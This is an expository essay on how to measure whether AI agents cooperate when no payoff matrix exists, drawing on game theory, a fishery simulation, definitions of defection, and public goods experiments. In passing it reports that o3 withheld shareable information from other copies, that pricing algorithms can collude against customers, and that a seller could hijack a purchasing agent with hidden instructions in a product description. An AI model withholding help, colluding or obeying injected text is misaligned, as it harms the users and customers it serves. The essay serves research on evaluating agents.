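# Measuring whether an AI agent is cooperating when there is no payoff matrix

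## What a payoff matrix supplies and what is missing without one

AI agents are systems that take many steps on their own towards a goal, and most are now built around large language models. They increasingly interact with other agents. For example, a purchasing agent haggles with a supplier's sales agent, or several coding agents change the same program. Anyone responsible for such an agent has reason to ask whether it cooperates, that is, whether it acts so that the parties do better together than they would if each pursued only its own interests. Cooperation is not always desirable. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) note in their research agenda, *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, that firms' pricing algorithms can also cooperate, by colluding at customers' expense.

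Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. With it, we can easily tell whether an agent is cooperating if we can write down a payoff matrix, a table giving every player's payoff for every combination of actions. Few of the settings where AI agents now work come with one. This matters because the table contains more information than it seems to.

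### The prisoner's dilemma

Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff, and the second is the column player's.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores one point more by defecting, whatever the other player does. Defecting scores 4 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. If both players reason this way, they score 1 each, although they could have scored 3 each by cooperating.

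The four payoffs have standard names. R is the reward for mutual cooperation (here 3), P the punishment for mutual defection (1), S the "sucker" payoff of a cooperator whose partner defects (0), and T the temptation to defect against a cooperator (4). Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, count a matrix as a social dilemma when its payoffs meet four conditions:

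- R > P, so both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
- R > S, so cooperating together beats being exploited.
- 2R > T + S, so cooperating together also beats an even chance of exploiting and being exploited.
- T > R (greed) or P > S (fear), so at least one motive to defect exists.

The prisoner's dilemma involves both motives, greed and fear. Chicken (R = 3, S = 1, T = 4, P = 0) involves only greed, and the Stag Hunt (R = 4, S = 0, T = 3, P = 1) involves only fear. In all three games, a player can have reason to act in a way that leaves the group worse off if everyone does it.

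The matrix also fixes each player's security value, or maximin value: the most a player can guarantee itself whatever the others do. If $U(x,y)$ is the player's expected payoff when it plays strategy $x$ and the others play $y$, the security value is

$$v = \max_x \min_y U(x,y).$$

A player's security value is the best of the worst results its strategies can give. In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator can get as little as 0 and a defector gets at least 1, so the security value is 1. A player can sometimes raise its guarantee by randomising. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an example in which the player's top row yields 0 or 3 and its bottom row 2 or −1, depending on the opponent's column. Neither row alone guarantees more than 0, but a coin flip between them averages 1 against either column, which is the security value.

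This minimum is a natural reference point for mutual benefit. Munoz de Cote and Littman (2012) observe in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games* that no rational player would agree to a plan that gives it less. They call the amount a player gets above its security value its advantage. Mutual cooperation in the table above gives each player an advantage of 2.

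### Four things in one table

The most useful part of the matrix for measurement is its labels. One action is labeled "cooperate", so a researcher can count how often an agent chooses it. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) defines its cooperation rate as the share of moves on which an agent chose the cooperating action. *CoopEval* (2026) uses the same kind of count and reports that current language models, without a mechanism to sustain cooperation, defect by default in social dilemmas, most often every time.

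In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), the model under test sees the whole matrix every round, with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, so neither side has to guess how many points an outcome is worth. The matrix fixes the points, but perhaps not the model's preferences. In game theory, payoffs represent utility, which ranks outcomes by how good they are for the player. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, point out that nobody knows what language models "want", and that experimenters cannot pay them as they pay human subjects. An experimenter who puts a matrix in a prompt is therefore relying on the model to act as if the points were its payoffs.

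A matrix also puts the players' payoffs side by side, which makes it easy to add them up. Adding them assumes that both players' payoffs are on a common scale, an assumption usually made without comment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry shows that the argument for defecting doesn't need this assumption, because it compares each player's payoffs only with that player's other payoffs. But any measure based on the group's total depends on it. If all the column player's payoffs are multiplied by ten, both players still rank the outcomes as before, so the dilemma is unchanged. However, mutual cooperation now totals 33, while the outcome in which the column player exploits the row player totals 40, so whether exploitation is "best for the group" depends on the choice of unit.

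The guaranteed minimum completes the list. It needs no further information, because the table already contains everything the other player can do.

### Policies, Markov games and a shared lake

Real dealings last longer than one move. The usual model for them is the Markov game, in which several agents act over time in a changing state, with a reward for each agent. Its designer specifies the possible states, what each agent can observe, the actions open to it, the probability of each next state given everyone's actions, and a reward $r_i$ for each agent $i$ at each step. An agent's policy is its whole rule for choosing actions from what it has observed. When every agent has a policy, agent $i$'s payoff is its expected sum of rewards,

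$$V_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r_i(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $s_t$ is the state at time $t$, $a_t$ the agents' joint action, and $\gamma$ a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. A matrix game is the special case with a single state.

A fishery example shows the difference, using numbers from GovSim. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced this simulation to test whether language models could manage a common resource. Most could not. Five fishers share a lake holding 100 tons of fish. Each month, for twelve months, every fisher privately requests a catch. If the requests add up to more than the stock, the five share the stock equally. Whatever is left doubles by the next month, up to 100 tons. A fisher's payoff is its total catch.

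The five fishers can sustainably catch ten tons each per month, because their total catch of 50 tons leaves 50, which double to 100. Each fisher then lands 120 tons over the year. If all five ask for eleven tons instead, the stock falls from 100 to 90, then 70, then 30, and in the fourth month they split the last 30 tons equally. Each ends the year with 39 tons.

The fishery is a Markov game, and none of its actions is labeled "cooperate". Ten tons is a sustainable catch from a full lake, but if the stock is down to 60 tons, five such catches leave only 10. An observer also can't infer the motive from the catch, since a fisher may hold back for the sake of the others or to have more fish for itself next month. For reasons like these, Leibo and colleagues treat cooperativeness as a property of policies rather than of single actions, and as a matter of degree. They sort whole policies into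 cooperating and defecting ones, then use these to estimate a payoff matrix by simulation.

The other three things are still available. The payoffs are known, and tons of fish are a common unit if a ton is worth the same to every fisher. Each fisher also has a guaranteed minimum of 20 tons, because a fisher that asks for all 100 tons in the first month receives at least an equal fifth. It cannot guarantee itself more, because the four others may also ask for everything that month, which would empty the lake. The sustainable plan gives each fisher 100 tons more than this minimum.

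This step requires a computer in longer games. For two-player games where the state is fully visible, Munoz de Cote and Littman treat the opponent as if its only aim were to hurt the player, then solve the resulting zero-sum game to any desired accuracy.

### When the rewards go, and then the rules

Some simulations have no reward function. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) tests language-model agents in situations such as haggling and collective labour action, which the agents conduct in ordinary prose. Its formal model keeps the states, observations, actions and transitions of a Markov game but drops the rewards. Without rewards, there are no payoffs, no scale for comparing them, and no guaranteed minimum. Smith and colleagues instead label strategies by hand, in advance, as cooperative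 or non-cooperative. They present this as a way around the old problem of comparing one party's welfare with another's, but it also means that the score can be no better than the labels.

Even there, somebody has designed the environment, but agents that trade, code or negotiate on the open internet have no such designer. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes agents that already deal with unknown counterparties there, under no common authority. Even if a purchasing agent values everything in money, so that its payoffs are clear, its security value can't be calculated. The seller could do more harm than refusing a deal. It could keep a deposit, pass the buyer's price limit to a rival, or hide instructions in a product description that hijack the agent. The formula takes a minimum over everything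 the other parties can do, which was possible for the lake because the rules list the other four fishers' actions. No such list exists for the seller's actions.

| Setting | Labelled actions | Known payoffs | Common scale | Guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff matrix | Yes | Yes | If its author assumes one | Yes |
| Markov game | No | Yes | If its author assumes one | Yes, sometimes at great computing cost |
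| Game without rewards | No | No | No | Only if somebody adds payoffs |
| Open internet | No | No | No | Not even with known payoffs |

### Ability, obedience and shared goals

Without labels, a researcher has to infer cooperation from behaviour, and several other things look like it. One confusion is between capability, what an agent is able to do, and propensity, what it tends to do. They call for different scales. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from a standard model of test-taking, in which the probability of success is $\sigma(a(\theta - b))$. Here $\theta$ is the agent's capability, $b$ the difficulty of the task, $a$ the steepness of the curve, and $\sigma$ an S-shaped function rising from 0 to 1. More capability never hurts. For a propensity they multiply two such curves,

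$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta)),$$

with $A$ a scaling factor, so that success is likely only while the propensity $\theta$ lies between a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$. Restraint in the fishery behaves like this. A fisher that takes thirty tons a month ruins the lake, and one that takes nothing while the others take ten lets ten tons a month go to waste.

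In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) define cooperativeness as the tendency to prefer joint outcomes and competitiveness as the tendency to prefer relative advantage. They treat the two separately because an agent can be high on both, as in team games, or low on both. An agent that never tries to beat anyone is therefore not necessarily cooperative.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes an experiment meant to separate inability from unwillingness. Ten copies of a model had to complete tasks using pieces of information that other copies held, and a copy lost nothing by sending a piece. In one condition, a program answered every request truthfully, so only the model's competence was being tested. In another, the program made all the requests and the model only had to answer them. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, completed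 95% of the achievable tasks in the first condition and 15% in the second, so it could evidently do the work but was not sharing. GPT-4.1-mini completed only 14% even when every request was answered, so much of its failure was due to a lack of skill.

The separation is less clear than those figures suggest. In ordinary play, o3-mini answered 95% of requests and the group completed half of the achievable tasks, but when the program made the requests instead, the group's output dropped to 17%. A model with a steady tendency to withhold should have done badly both times. Perhaps the large number of automatic requests changed how the model behaved.

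In the same experiment, Yadav and colleagues told every agent to maximise the group's revenue and to cooperate. An agent that shared may have been cooperative or merely obedient, and we can tell which only when the instruction is removed or reversed. This is a concern with current models because Perrault and Wilder report that changing the framing of a task, or the role it suggests to the agent, can change behaviour dramatically.

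Coordination between agents with identical goals is a separate case. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes settings where all agents receive one common reward from mixed-motive settings, where their interests partly agree and partly conflict. With a common reward and full information, planning for the group is the same problem as planning for one agent. Two robots meeting in a corridor can pass if both keep right or both keep left, but without a convention one may keep right and the other left, and they block each other even though neither has defected. Success is also ambiguous evidence of cooperation, because agents that share a goal help one another as long as they share it. Perrault and Wilder suggest looking at what happens when interests diverge. An agent that helps a copy of itself only because they want the same thing should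 stop, while one that cares about the copy's success should continue.

Construct validity is how well a score reflects the property its users take it to measure. A tally of ten-ton catches can be perfectly accurate and still have low construct validity as a measure of cooperation if the fishers were obeying an order or saving the stock for themselves.

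## Definitions of cooperation and defection for general situations

Checking whether ten-ton catches measure cooperation requires a definition of cooperation that works without labelled actions. AI alignment researcher Alex Turner offers one for any game with known payoffs in *What Counts as Defection?* (2020). Turner starts with defection and treats it as gaining at the group's expense.

### Gaining at the group's expense

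The baseline is a strategy profile $s$, which lists one strategy for each player. Each player $j$ has a payoff $P_j$ and a weight $\alpha_j$, zero or more, which sets how much its payoff counts in the group's total. Suppose player $i$ switches to an action $a$ while the others keep their strategies, written $s_{-i}$. The switch is a defection from $s$ if it meets two conditions:

$$P_i(a, s_{-i}) > P_i(s_i, s_{-i}) \quad \text{(personal gain)}$$

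$$\sum_j \alpha_j P_j(a, s_{-i}) < \sum_j \alpha_j P_j(s_i, s_{-i}) \quad \text{(social loss)}$$

In the prisoner's dilemma above, with equal weights, a player that abandons mutual cooperation raises its own payoff from 3 to 4 and lowers the total from 6 to 4, so this is also a defection in Turner's sense. Cooperation then means that the players keep to a profile even though at least one of them could defect from it. If no player is tempted to defect, there is no cooperation either.

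Under this definition, nobody can defect in a common-payoff game, because everyone has the same payoff, so whatever raises the actor's payoff can't lower the weighted sum. Nobody can defect in a constant-sum game such as chess either if the weights are equal, because one side's gain is exactly the other's loss and the weighted sum stays the same. Defection is possible if the weights are unequal. For example, if a player with weight one takes a point from a player with weight two, the weighted sum falls by one.

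In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Defection requires a personal gain, so no player can defect from an equilibrium. A Pareto improvement, a change that leaves nobody worse off, is never a defection either, because the weighted sum of payoffs can't fall if no payoff falls and no weight is negative.

Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is a Nash equilibrium, so by the result about equilibria, two players who always defect do not count as defecting if the baseline is their own usual behavior. A researcher who wants to call them defectors has to choose mutual cooperation as the baseline. Turner accepts that this choice is a free parameter, and suggests that researchers studying simulated agents pick a desired strategy profile, such as one in which nobody attacks, and look for defections from it.

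Turner also proves that players can defect in the Stag Hunt and in Chicken, but this use of "defect" doesn't always match the ordinary one. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can settle for a hare. With the payoffs given earlier (R = 4, S = 0, T = 3, P = 1), hunting hare is a defection whenever the partner is less than 50% likely to hunt stag, even if the partner is certain to hunt hare. In that case, also hunting hare raises the hunter's payoff from 0 to 1 but lowers the partner's from 3 to 1. Most people would call that prudence, and one reader of the post objected that nobody should punish a hunter for staying away from a stag hunt that clearly won't happen.

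### One double catch, three verdicts

In a game that lasts several months, the "action" in the definition is a whole policy. Suppose the five fishers plan to take ten tons each per month. Four always ask for ten, but the fifth takes twenty in the first month and asks for ten from then on. The stock starts at 100 tons, then falls to 80, 60 and 20. In the fourth month the five split the last 20 tons equally, which empties the lake.

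| Months counted | Fifth fisher's catch (planned) | Group's catch (planned) | Verdict with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 (10) | 60 (50) | No defection |
| 2 | 30 (20) | 110 (100) | No defection |
| 3 | 40 (30) | 160 (150) | No defection |
| 4 | 44 (40) | 180 (200) | Defection |
| 5 | 44 (50) | 180 (250) | Mistake |

For three months, the fifth fisher is ten tons ahead and nobody else has lost anything, so the double catch looks like a Pareto improvement. After four months, the fisher is still ahead but the group is 20 tons behind, so the double catch meets both conditions for defection, personal gain and group loss. By the fifth month, the group's loss is even larger, but the fisher has lost too, so the double catch no longer counts as defection.

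Even when payoffs are counted to the end of the twelve-month simulated year, the classification of the double catch depends on the month. In month one it is a mistake, since it leaves the fisher with 44 tons instead of 120. In month nine, with four months left to count, it is a defection, and in month ten or later it harms nobody. The classification changes because fish still in the lake at the end of the year count for nothing. If each fisher's payoff also includes a fifth of the remaining stock, then after one month the fifth fisher has 36 tons instead of 30 and the group has 140 instead of 150, so the double catch is a defection from the start.

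The verdict also depends on how the others would react, because the definition holds their policies fixed rather than their catches. Suppose their policy is to cut back to five tons each for one month whenever the stock drops to 80. The lake then refills by month three. Over the year the fifth fisher lands 130 tons instead of 120 and the group lands 590 instead of 600, so what was a mistake now counts as a defection. A tester therefore has to specify the horizon, the value of whatever is left at the end and the others' reactions before applying the definition, and nobody has specified these for an agent on the open internet.

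### Whose payoffs count, and what the players agreed

Readers' strongest objections to Turner's definition concerned the weights. One reader imagined leaving potatoes for an absent neighbour and taking some of the neighbour's milk in return, and asked how much milk would make this theft. Market prices could settle the question, but a desert island has none. The reader added that if people may choose the weights freely, anyone can excuse a selfish act by declaring that their own gains matter more. Turner replied that he was only defining defection for given weights, not claiming which weights are fair. He suggested giving simulated agents identical reward functions.

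That defends the definition, but the tester still has to choose the weights, and how much the choice matters varies from case to case. After four months of fishing, the fifth fisher has gained four tons and each of the others has lost six. The double catch is a defection unless the fifth fisher's tons count at least six times as much as anyone else's, so people with different views about fairness can agree on it. The verdict in the prisoner's dilemma is more sensitive to the weights. If the column player's payoffs are multiplied by ten, as in the earlier example, its switch away from mutual cooperation is no longer a defection with equal weights. A tester who is unsure of the weights can at least report the range of weights over which a verdict holds.

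The weights also determine who belongs to the group. In Turner's example, a spy who leaks secrets to Russia defects against America, but one reader pointed out that such a leak might help the rest of the world more than it harms Americans. The same issue arises with price-fixing algorithms, where a firm that undercuts its cartel defects if only the sellers have weight, but not if their customers also have enough weight.

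Another reader thought defection had more to do with broken agreements. On this view, a player or subgroup defects when it profits by departing from the strategy the group expects of it. Turner asked whether a negotiator would be defecting by proposing an even split of a resource when the expected plan was that nobody gets any. The reader said yes, if the negotiators had agreed to that plan, unless the agreement allowed changes that hurt nobody.

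In the fishery, the two definitions classify some catches differently. If the five agreed on ten tons each, a double catch breaks the agreement in month one, month nine or month ten, whatever the totals. Without an agreement, a double catch is not a breach, even in month nine, when it leaves the others with fewer fish. Broken agreements are easier to measure where a contract spells out the terms, because the tester doesn't have to choose weights or a time horizon. But this approach doesn't work for strangers who have agreed on nothing, and it counts a firm that quits a cartel as a defector.

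The reader who gave the potato example proposed another way to avoid weights, which was to ask whether a party knowingly or carelessly makes moves that lead below the Pareto frontier. An outcome is on the frontier if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. Spilling the milk out of spite leads below the frontier, whereas haggling over it does not. Turner rejected this definition because it would not count exploiting a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma, the standard case of defection, as defection. That outcome is also on the frontier, since no other outcome gives the exploiter a payoff as high as 4.

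The reader's best evidence was an experiment with a repeated prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs favoured one of the two players. The disadvantaged player sometimes defected to even out the payoffs, and thought this was fair. The other player thought both should always cooperate, and defected to enforce that. The reader interpreted this as a disagreement about the terms of cooperation, not about whether to cooperate. This is plausible, but it relies on the players' comments about what they were thinking, because a count of their moves would show only that both defected.

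### Benefits that explain the behaviour

Evolutionary biologists find cooperation hard to define even though they have a common unit of benefit, the number of surviving offspring. In *Social semantics*, West, Griffin and Gardner (2007) reserve the word for behaviour that benefits another individual and that natural selection favours at least partly because of that benefit. The selection condition excludes by-products. Elephant dung feeds dung beetles, but that isn't why elephants produce it. Similarly, two species of bacteria that live on each other's waste both gain but aren't cooperating. They would be if one had evolved to produce more waste because this helped the other, which then supplied more in return.

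Cooperation in this sense, unlike in Turner's, can be in the actor's own interest. West and colleagues give the example of a pair in which each individual can give up $x$ to produce a benefit of $3x$, which the two share equally. If only one contributes, it ends up $x/2$ better off than if it had done nothing, and its partner $3x/2$ better off. Contributing leaves an individual better off whatever the partner does, so neither is tempted to stop. Contributing is therefore not cooperation under Turner's definition, but it is under the biologists' if the partner's benefit helps explain the behaviour.

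In the same example, the contributor ends up with less than its partner, and some biologists have called such behaviour altruistic for that reason. West and colleagues reject that label because the contributor is still better off than if it had not contributed. Someone who compares an AI agent's earnings with its partner's could likewise mistake a profitable policy for a sacrifice.

They define costs and benefits over a whole lifetime, so help that is costly now but repaid later counts as mutually beneficial, not altruistic. They concede that lifetime effects are hard to measure and that describing immediate effects is sometimes more practical.

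An AI agent has no offspring, and the nearest counterpart to natural selection is its training. The question would be whether training reinforced the behaviour because it helped others or for an unrelated reason. A developer may be able to tell from the training records, but an outside tester usually sees only the behaviour, and training could have reinforced the same act of sharing for either reason.

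### Shared goals and intentions

Philosophers mostly define cooperation by what the parties intend. In Tuomela's *What is Cooperation?* (1993), people act jointly in the full sense only if they share an intention based on an agreement, which may be unspoken. Passers-by who run to push back a bus sliding down a slippery hill have the same goal, but if they have no such agreement, Tuomela calls their effort "coaction". He thinks that players who "cooperate" in a prisoner's dilemma are often only coacting.

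Even a joint action need not be cooperative. Tuomela distinguishes whether an activity is cooperative in kind from whether people carry it out cooperatively. An activity is cooperative in kind if helping the others do their parts well also serves one's own aims in it, as when people carry a table upstairs. Chess and trade are not, because helping the other side leaves the helper worse off. People carry out an activity cooperatively if they do their own parts willingly, take on a reasonable share of any extra work it needs, and are ready to give further help whenever its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Someone who lets the others bear the table's weight is taking part uncooperatively in a cooperative activity.

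This attitude need not be kind or even freely chosen. Someone forced by a threat into a business venture may still take part willingly to avoid the punishment, and Tuomela counts that as cooperation. By the same reasoning, an agent that shares information only because it was instructed to could still be cooperating.

Later philosophers have asked how many of these conditions are necessary. Paternotte (2014), in *Minimal Cooperation*, considers mass actions such as demonstrations, where most participants don't know one another. He weakens the usual conditions on what people intend and know, but makes rationality part of the definition. Kirk Ludwig, in a chapter of Fiebich's collection *Minimal Cooperation and Shared Agency* (2020), rejects the rationality requirement and keeps shared intention central. For Ludwig, full cooperation also requires an absence of conflict, willingness to help and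 full effort, but people can drop any of these and still cooperate to a degree. For example, workers who stage a slowdown withhold effort but still partly cooperate with management.

A definition of cooperation that doesn't require intentions is attractive because it is disputed whether language models have intentions in the relevant sense. Ritchie argues in *Minimal Cooperation and Group Roles* that members of an organised group can cooperate by playing their roles in its structure towards a common goal. They may not know one another, and in a spy network they may not even know the goal. A tester could check from outside whether a team of coding agents with assigned roles is cooperating in this sense. The definition doesn't help with agents that meet outside an organised group, and it can't distinguish an eager team member from a grudging one.

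### Accidental help, punishment and hard bargaining

Suppose a fishing agent asks for ten tons every month only because ten is the default value in the request form. If the other four also keep to the plan, this is cooperation on Turner's definition, because the profile survives although the agent could have defected. The agent's reason for holding back doesn't matter on this definition. For West and colleagues, any benefit to the others is a by-product, like the elephant's dung, unless somebody set the default to protect the lake. It is not cooperation for Tuomela either, since the agent has no joint intention with the others.

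Punishment is harder to classify because it harms somebody on purpose. Suppose a player in the prisoner's dilemma has been cooperating with a defector and now defects in return. This raises its own payoff from 0 to 1 but lowers the total from 4 to 2, so the retaliation is a defection if both players' payoffs are weighted equally. It is not a defection if the other player's payoff counts for less than a third as much as the punisher's, or if the calculation covers enough time to include any cooperation that the punishment restores. A punishment that lowers the punisher's own payoff is never a defection, however much damage it does, because defection requires a personal gain.

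West and colleagues classify punishment by its effects. It is selfish if it benefits the punisher by increasing cooperation in its group, altruistic if it leaves the punisher worse off but makes the cheat cooperate with the punisher's relatives, and spiteful if it helps those relatives by weakening their competitors. Tuomela's account more readily allows punishment to count as cooperation, since he lists pressure on other participants among the extra contributions that a joint action may need. Fining the fisher who took twenty tons could then be part of cooperating, if the five had a joint plan and the fine served it. To tell enforcement from aggression, a tester needs to know what happened before the harmful act and what plan, if any, it was meant to protect.

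Hard bargaining is the case most likely to matter for commercial agents. Say a buyer's agent values some goods at 100, the seller's costs are 60, and the baseline is a price of 80, so that each side gains 20. The buyer's agent holds out and gets the goods for 65, so it gains 35 and the seller gains 5. With equal weights this is not a defection, because the total is still 40. If the haggling costs each side 2, the gains are 33 and 3, the total drops to 36, and holding out is a defection. It is also a defection without any haggling costs if the seller's gains have the greater weight. Under the broken-agreement view, none of these is a defection unless the parties had already agreed on 80.

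On the biologists' approach, the result depends largely on how the tester describes the behaviour. Buying the goods at 65 leaves the seller 5 better off than no sale, but holding out for 65 leaves the seller 15 worse off than selling at 80. Tuomela classes the exchange itself as noncooperative, because each side does worse by helping the other get a better price. But the parties can still carry it out cooperatively. For example, a buyer's agent that concedes nothing on price can answer the seller's questions promptly and help with the paperwork.

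## How economics experiments measure cooperation

Turner's definition requires payoffs, which economists create by paying people. In a typical experiment, volunteers make decisions that affect one another's earnings, and they keep what they earn. The experimenter sets the amounts so that helping the group costs the helper money. The amount a person gives up can then serve as a measure of cooperation.

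### The public goods game

A standard design for groups is the public goods game. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, used a version with four players. Each has 20 tokens, which are worth money, and divides them between a private account and a group project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, whoever put it there. If player $j$ contributes $g_j$, player $i$ earns

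$$\pi_i = 20 - g_i + 0.4\sum_{j=1}^{4} g_j.$$

A player who contributes one token ends up 0.6 tokens poorer, while the group as a whole receives 1.6 tokens. If all four players contribute everything, each earns 32 tokens. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20, which is also the security value, because a player who keeps everything can't earn less. If one player keeps everything and the other three contribute everything, the first earns 44 and the others earn 24 each. This lowers the group's total from 128 to 116, so keeping everything is a defection from full contribution in Turner's sense.

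These numbers are earnings, though, and the players may care about more than their own earnings. Suppose a player values a token in somebody else's hands at $w$ times a token in her own. Contributing one more token changes her real payoff by

$$-0.6 + 3 \times 0.4\,w = 1.2w - 0.6,$$

which is positive if $w$ is more than one half. Such a player does best by contributing everything, whatever the others do. She faces a dilemma in money but none in her real payoffs.

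Economists use this gap to infer people's motives. People who understood the game and wanted only money for themselves would contribute nothing. A contribution is therefore evidence of some other motive, which must be worth at least 0.6 tokens to the giver for each token contributed. This inference works only if the giver knows what the contribution costs.

### Asking for a contribution at every level

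A single contribution is hard to interpret because it reflects both a player's willingness to give and their guess about the other players. Someone who gives nothing may be selfish, or may be willing to give but expect nothing from the others. Fischbacher and colleagues separated these two explanations with a variant of the strategy method, in which players state in advance what they would do in each possible situation.

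Each player first made an ordinary contribution, then filled in a table with 21 rows, one for each average amount, from 0 to 20 tokens, that the other three might contribute. A die roll picked one member of each group whose table would count, while the other three members' ordinary contributions counted. For example, if those three gave 4, 6 and 8 tokens, the average was 6, so the fourth player gave whatever they had entered in the row for 6. If that was 5, the project received 23 tokens. Since any row could affect how much real money players earned, they had a reason to take every row seriously. They also played only once, so nobody could profit from building a reputation.

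A selfish player who understands the game should enter zero in every row. Of the 44 students who took part, 13 did so, and Fischbacher and colleagues classed them as free riders. Another 22 were "conditional cooperators", who gave more when the others gave more. Only four of these matched the others exactly, and those who didn't match usually gave less. Six students roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens, then gave less as the others gave more. The remaining three fitted none of these patterns.

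The way contributions vary across the table provides information about motives that a single contribution doesn't. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* points out that people who want to raise the group's total, or who simply enjoy giving, should give the same amount in every row. Contributions that rise from row to row suggest fairness or reciprocity instead.

It could also explain why contributions usually fall when a group plays repeatedly. For example, a group might have two free riders, who give nothing, and two players who match the average that the other three gave in the previous round. If the two matchers start at 10 tokens, each gives 3.3 in the next round, then 1.1, and so on. Contributions fall toward zero although no player has changed their rule, so a falling total doesn't show that anyone has become less cooperative.

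Researchers often reduce the table to one number. *The determinants of trust*, which used samples from six countries, scored each person by the slope of their own contribution against the others' contribution. Someone who always matches the others has a slope of one. But a person who gives everything in every row has a slope of zero, as does a free rider. The slope measures responsiveness, so researchers also need the average contribution to tell these two people apart.

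The strategy method may also change the behaviour it measures. Columbus and Böhm (2021), in *Norm shifts under the strategy method*, asked people in a prisoner's dilemma what they expected of their partner and compared their conditional answers with their ordinary choices. The conditional answers were more selfish than the ordinary choices of people with matching expectations. The difference came entirely from conditional cooperators who expected little cooperation. When they chose without knowing what their partner would do, they cooperated more than their conditional answers implied.

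### Generosity towards computers

The 2001 data already contained a hint of misunderstanding. All 44 students had correctly answered ten control questions about the game, yet the 13 free riders, who gave nothing in any row of the table, gave an average of 2 tokens in their ordinary contributions. A selfish player who gives in the hope that a conditional cooperator will respond still loses tokens if the cooperator only matches the average of the three ordinary contributions. Each extra token raises that average by a third of a token, so the cooperator adds a third of a token, which returns 0.13 tokens to the giver. The project also returns 0.4 tokens directly, so the giver gets back 0.53 tokens for each one given.

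Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) tested for confusion by having people play with a computer instead of other people. Participants read the original instructions, then were told that they would first play a special case, "in a group of just you and the COMPUTER". The computer chose the other three contributions at random, and only the human received money. Giving helped nobody else, so a generous person had as little reason to give as a selfish one. About half of the participants were still conditional cooperators, about the same share as in 2001, and they misunderstood the game more often than the free riders did. In the University of Oxford's announcement, *New experiments challenge economic game assumptions* (2016), Burton-Chellew said that many so-called conditional cooperators seemed to think generosity would make them money.

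An economist disputed this reading in a blog post, *Conditional cooperation* (2016), suggesting that people had understood the game but had not taken in the lines about the computer. In other experiments, conditional cooperators change their behaviour when the incentives change, so it would be odd if they noticed a change of partner and did not respond at all.

A much larger experiment in Lausanne makes that explanation less likely. In *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022), 845 people completed the table twice, once for human partners and once for computers. Before the computer version, they had to click a button to state that they understood they were grouped only with the computer.

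| | With humans | With computers |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution | 34% of tokens | 30% of tokens |
| Conditional cooperators | 76% | 69% |
| Free riders | 10% | 17% |

Of the 638 people who cooperated conditionally with humans, 550 did the same with computers. Only 7% of all participants cooperated conditionally with humans and gave nothing to computers, which is what a fair-minded person who understood the game should do. Some participants saw a table already filled in with zeros, so giving nothing took no effort, but 70% of them changed the entries and paid to "help" the computers.

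Besides confusion, people may cooperate with computers out of habit, or because they don't believe the instructions. The Lausanne study acknowledges both possibilities, but argues that the habit could equally carry over to a one-off game with strangers, and that people who distrust the laboratory may also doubt that their human partners are real. In either case, a contribution to humans doesn't reveal a considered preference about their welfare.

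### Would better instructions solve the problem?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, gave participants more training and required them to answer every quiz question correctly before continuing. Participants then gave significantly more to humans than to computers, and the mix of player types also differed between the two. At most 4% wrongly answered a question about how much to contribute to maximise their own earnings. Wang and colleagues concluded that contributions reveal social preferences when people understand the game.

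Much of the dispute since then has been about what counts as understanding the game. The 2016 experiment included a question on whether the contribution that earns a player most depends on what the others contribute. The correct answer is no, because a player loses 0.6 on each token contributed, whatever the others do. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point out that 74% of participants in Wang and colleagues' second experiment got this question wrong after passing the quiz. They suspect that some participants thought their own contribution could influence the others' choices in the same round.

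The blog post argued that this question tests whether people think like free riders. That objection seems weak, because the question is only about how a player should maximise earnings, and a generous person can answer it as well as a selfish one. A fairer objection is that the question is abstract, and that someone can get it wrong and still know that each token given away costs money.

Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, point out that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with the usual, shorter training, so they can't show that their longer training reduced confusion. Participants who received the longer training still gave substantial amounts to computers.

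Two other experiments test more directly whether players give because they misunderstand the game, and their results support opposite answers. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, told some players which strategies maximise individual income and group income, and told others nothing. If players gave because they didn't know these strategies, the information should have changed how much they gave, but it had no significant effect. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* varied what players could see between rounds. Contributions fell most when players could see their own earnings, whether or not they could also see what others gave. This suggests that players were learning that giving costs them money, which is an alternative to the explanation that conditional cooperators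 were reacting to free riders.

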